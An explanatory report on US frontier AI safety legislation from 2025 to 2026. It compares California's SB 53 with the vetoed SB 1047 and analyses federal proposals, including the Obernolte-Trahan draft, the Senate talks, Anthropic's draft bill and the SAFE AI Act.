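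All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law also bars developers from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks or violations, but its new protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

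| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care against critical harm; the state could sue for damages | No general duty of care; penalties for failing to publish or report, misleading statements, or breaking the company's own protocol |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None required; large developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
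| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training computing, then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $12 million for a model that cost $120 million in computing. But SB 53's penalties are easier to impose. California can now penalize a company just for failing to publish its protocol, while SB 1047 generally required harm or an imminent threat. SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty.

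SB 53's penalty punishes violations of the disclosure rules and of a company's own protocol, and the law leaves victims' rights under other laws intact. The Public Press misread the penalty as a price for deaths when it calculated that $1 million for a disaster with 50 victims came to $20,000 per life.

### The companies' positions

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the main amendments, and was the first large AI company to do so. Amodei told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that SB 1047 had been too rigid because its "precise tests" would quickly go out of date. That criticism fits the early drafts better than the final bill, which let companies write their own protocols. He liked SB 53's focus on transparency and its distinction between large and small companies.

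Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so the law would require relatively little new work from it and would stop rivals from doing less. Anthropic argued in its letter to the legislature that competition could otherwise lead developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. The argument is self-interested, but it is also a sensible reason to make a voluntary practice compulsory.

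OpenAI wanted companies that followed federal or international frameworks to count as complying with state rules. The law partly allows this by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard in place of California's incident-reporting rules, if that standard is roughly as strict or stricter. Google took no public position. Meta had launched a political fund to resist regulation, but after the signing it called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

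The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They argued that a revenue threshold would miss small companies with dangerous models, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Newsom's working group had given the same warning, so the concern did not come only from lobbyists. However, addressing it would mean putting heavier duties on smaller companies, which startups had fought in 2024.

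The groups also objected to a "$1 million fine for a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. The fine depends on how serious the violation is, and $1 million is the maximum. Their complaint about the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents was stronger, since a company may not understand an incident by then, but the law lets it amend its report later.

The tech industry also influenced legislation unrelated to catastrophic risks. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the industry's concerns had helped to stop AB 1018, Bauer-Kahan's bill against discrimination by automated tools in areas such as hiring and housing. Bauer-Kahan held the bill back herself on 12 September, the day the Assembly passed SB 53.

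### Newsom signs

Newsom had until 13 October to decide on SB 53. On 18 September, Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Weighs Novel AI Bills vs. Tech Economy* (2025) described his choice as a dilemma between Silicon Valley's dominance in AI and lawmakers' attempts to limit its harms. He signed the bill on 29 September. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) correctly explained that the law would impose duties on all developers above the computing threshold and require more detailed disclosures from those with more than $500 million in revenue. It also reported that Wiener had tailored the law to win Newsom's support.

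Newsom said the law protected the public while allowing the AI industry to grow. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), gave as further reasons that the law followed the working group's recommendations and that the federal government had failed to act. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, joined the group's other leaders in welcoming SB 53 as a move toward "trust but verify". The law requires less verification than their report recommended because the legislature had removed the audits.

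SB 53 does not address Newsom's main objections to SB 1047, since it too covers only the largest models, regardless of how people use them. The main differences are that SB 53 requires much less of developers and that Newsom had a report from his own experts to support it. Wiener seems to have persuaded Newsom by reducing the requirements.

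## Reporting on federal AI rules, December 2025 to December 2026

The Senate's rejection of the moratorium left states free to keep passing AI laws, and by the end of 2025 the debate in Washington had shifted from stopping those laws to replacing them. Over the next year, the White House, members of both chambers and Anthropic proposed federal rules. Bloomberg Law's website published news stories, an editorial and an article by two members of Congress on the subject. The pages look similar, so readers need to check which kind they are reading.

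### Bloomberg's case for a single rule book

Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Should Have a Single Rule Book to Follow* is an unsigned editorial published on 4 December 2025. Non-subscribers can read only the opening. In it, the editors note that AI had attracted about $150 billion in private investment, and they cite a Goldman Sachs Research estimate that generative AI could add $7 trillion to the world economy over a decade. They ask whether, given this success, it is wise to put "50 different US statehouses" in charge of regulation, and point out that state lawmakers introduced some 600 AI bills in 2024 and more in 2025.

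The industry's success is weak evidence for this conclusion, because the money arrived while states were introducing all those bills. AI companies might have grown even faster without the bills, but showing that would require an example, such as a product that a state law delayed. The number of bills is also a poor measure of the burden on companies, as it was in the moratorium debate.

A better argument for a single rule book is that a developer trains a frontier model once and sells it in every state, so a strict law in California can determine what people in Ohio get, although they had no vote on it. But if Congress overrides state laws and then fails to agree on federal ones, companies have no rules to follow. Defenders of state laws also value them as experiments, and most of the federal proposals of 2026 borrowed heavily from SB 53.

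The editorial is an opinion piece, and Bloomberg Opinion's columnists had other concerns. The day before the editorial, Olson (2025) described in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* how Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister who organized the first AI Safety Summit, had come to think the right course was "not to regulate". Olson (2026) wrote in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that government oversight was the one thing AI lacked, and that Britain was better placed than the United States to provide it.

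Later in December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered onerous. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, the technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters opposed it. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, separately objected to the Federal Communications Commission's attempts to preempt state AI laws. An act of Congress would give preemption a stronger legal basis.

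### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass an act preempting state AI laws. Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), a Bloomberg Government story, reported that the framework would replace the "patchwork" of state rules with uniform federal ones. It would shield AI developers from lawsuits and preempt state laws on their liability. Under the framework, Congress would not require developers to license the material they train models on, and would not create a new agency to write AI rules. The framework would ban government intervention in AI content.

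The liability shield matters most for safety. In 2025, supporters of the moratorium had argued that ordinary law would still protect people if Congress stopped states from regulating AI. That argument is weaker if Congress also limits lawsuits against developers. A victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, might have no state safety law to rely on and less chance of winning damages. How much less would depend on the shield's wording.

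Bloomberg Government wrote that a lack of consensus "could doom the effort". Republican leaders promised to work with Democrats, whose votes they needed to overcome a Senate filibuster. The story imprecisely described the framework as "directing Congress" to preempt state laws. A president can only recommend legislation, and Congress had rejected preemption eight months earlier.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

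The first detailed bipartisan proposal came from the House on 4 June, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated her to support a bill. LawAI thought the draft deserved the attention it received, but noted that its sponsors were fairly junior and did not appear to have their party leaders' support.

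The safety rules resemble those in California's SB 53. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The thresholds for catastrophic risk are nearly the same as in SB 53. The framework would also have to cover the security of model weights and the risks from models a company uses internally.

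The draft goes further than SB 53 in two ways. It requires independent audits, a requirement the California legislature had removed from SB 53. It also allows penalties of up to $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation.

In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, but they could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would preempt a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data, and part of another California law on content watermarks. The office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft does not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

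Before the release, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, had run advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. MacKenzie, writing for the group in *Reps Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, warned that laws protecting children, artists and civil rights were at stake.

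This warning is hard to reconcile with the exception for use and deployment, but development and use are not always easy to separate. If a state required chatbots to refuse to give children advice on self-harm, that would seem to be a rule about use. But a developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and could argue in court that the state was regulating development. The group's claim therefore describes the draft too broadly, but it is a reasonable warning about lawsuits.

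The three-year limit is a concession compared with the ten-year moratorium, but three years is still a long time in AI policy. A three-year ban that began when Wiener introduced SB 1047 would still have been in force when the draft appeared.

### The sponsors' article for Bloomberg Law

Obernolte and Trahan explained their draft the same day in Bloomberg Law's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The article is outside commentary, with a note at the end that it does not necessarily reflect the opinion of the publisher or its owners. The law firm DLA Piper's summary of the draft, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), also calls it an op-ed. Unlike the December editorial, the op-ed can be read in full without a subscription.

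The sponsors argue that the most advanced systems "are built in one state and used in all 50", so protection should not depend on a person's zip code. This is a more persuasive case for federal rules than one based on the industry's size, because it appeals to people in states without a safety law as well as to companies. The sponsors also credit California, New York and Illinois with "serious work". They spend several paragraphs on jobs. The draft would improve federal data on AI's effects on employment and require more transparency when AI is a substantial factor in some mass layoffs.

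However, they never use the word "preemption" or mention the three-year limit. They describe "one national standard" as an alternative to dozens of legal regimes, so readers have to infer that the draft would override existing laws. Anyone who read only the article would miss the most disputed part of the proposal.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the frontier safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as drawn from the broader June draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements increase with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The White House was a likely obstacle, since Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate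 AI* (2026) reported in June that the administration had been skeptical of any approach imposing strict requirements on companies. Trump's executive order that week had only asked developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for review.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

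### The Senate talks

In September the Senate briefly seemed likely to move first. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who had tried to rescue the moratorium in 2025; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

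*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the bill's terms, which Reuters obtained from two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

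A duty of care would have brought back the central idea of SB 1047, which SB 53 had dropped. The Senate version went further than either California bill by letting the government block a model's release. SB 1047 had left developers to judge whether their own models were too dangerous to release.

The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Nobody had published a text, so these terms were a negotiating position that could easily have changed.

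Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) listed Kennedy's bill alongside a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley and a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. None of the three had a timetable for a vote. In the House, party leaders disagreed about whether to regulate AI at all. Speaker Mike Johnson thought AI companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to act immediately.

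Congress also had little time, because most members were about to leave Washington until after the November elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump remained opposed to regulation. By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

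### What the companies wanted

OpenAI had argued since 2024 that frontier safety rules belonged in Washington, and by the summer of 2026 its main rivals were also asking for federal or international oversight. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compared the proposals of three chief executives:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release immediately.
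- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, like the one for American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models as leverage.

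All three wanted to limit the rules to the few models powerful enough to create catastrophic or strategic risks. This would exempt most of the industry, including the startups that had fought SB 1047.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and published the text. Bloomberg followed with a short story that credited Politico with reporting the news first. The Indian newspaper *Deccan Chronicle* carried the story, credited to Bloomberg, as *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Bloomberg also quoted a statement that the bill represented proposals Anthropic had already been advocating in its "Advanced AI Framework".

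The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Bloomberg accurately summarized the three threats but wrote "killing or injuring", leaving out "seriously". Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) both included the word. The omission makes the government's power sound broader than it would be, since a model that posed a risk of minor injuries to 60 people would not qualify.

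Bloomberg also wrote that the government could block a model "if it's determined" to pose such a risk. Under the draft, a federal court would decide that, and the Commerce Department would have to petition the court and prove its case. No other agency could suspend a model. The Senate negotiators had considered letting the government act first and the company sue afterward. Anthropic's procedure is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's proposal in July for an agency that could block a release immediately.

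Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, sets out the case against the draft. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from allowing the release. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law, partly because the bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

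An emergency order with prompt court review afterward would suit an imminent danger better than a lawsuit that has to succeed first, and it would also guard against abuse. There is a reasonable argument for involving a court, because blocking a model could cost a company billions of dollars and an administration could use that power to punish a developer it disliked. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch".

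Outside evaluators would check the companies' models and practices, and would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. They would have to register with the department but would not need a license. Companies could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The rule on fees does not solve this problem, because a company could still decline to rehire an evaluator who reported its model as dangerous.

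Hashim's other objection was that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override frontier laws such as SB 53, so only Congress could tighten the rules. This is a serious weakness, given how long Congress had already taken. But Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and the automation of AI research.

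Hashim concluded that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. The text is consistent with that, but also with a sincere fear of government abuse, and it cannot show which mattered more. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### After the November elections

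The elections changed the prospects for legislation, but the main obstacle was still the presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers to override. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) noted that members of the new Congress wanted strict AI regulation but would have to get it past a veto. Londono hoped this would produce a light-touch law. It could equally produce no law, if Democrats decided that weak federal rules were not worth the loss of state rules.

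A new House proposal avoids that trade. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require frontier developers to produce safety frameworks and incident reports. It would also create civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy also welcomed the room it left for Utah.

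Leaving out preemption answers Carson's objection to the June draft, but preemption was what Bloomberg's editorial board and the companies wanted most. A developer would have to follow the federal rules and could still face stricter ones in California or New York. The sponsors may therefore find it harder to win over the industry and the White House.

In early December 2026 the SAFE AI Act was still an outline, and its sponsors were asking for comments before they wrote the bill. Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act or any other general safety law for frontier models. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unpassed bills expire, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to introduce theirs again. Until Congress acts, the binding safety rules written specifically for frontier developers come mainly from states, including California's SB 53.
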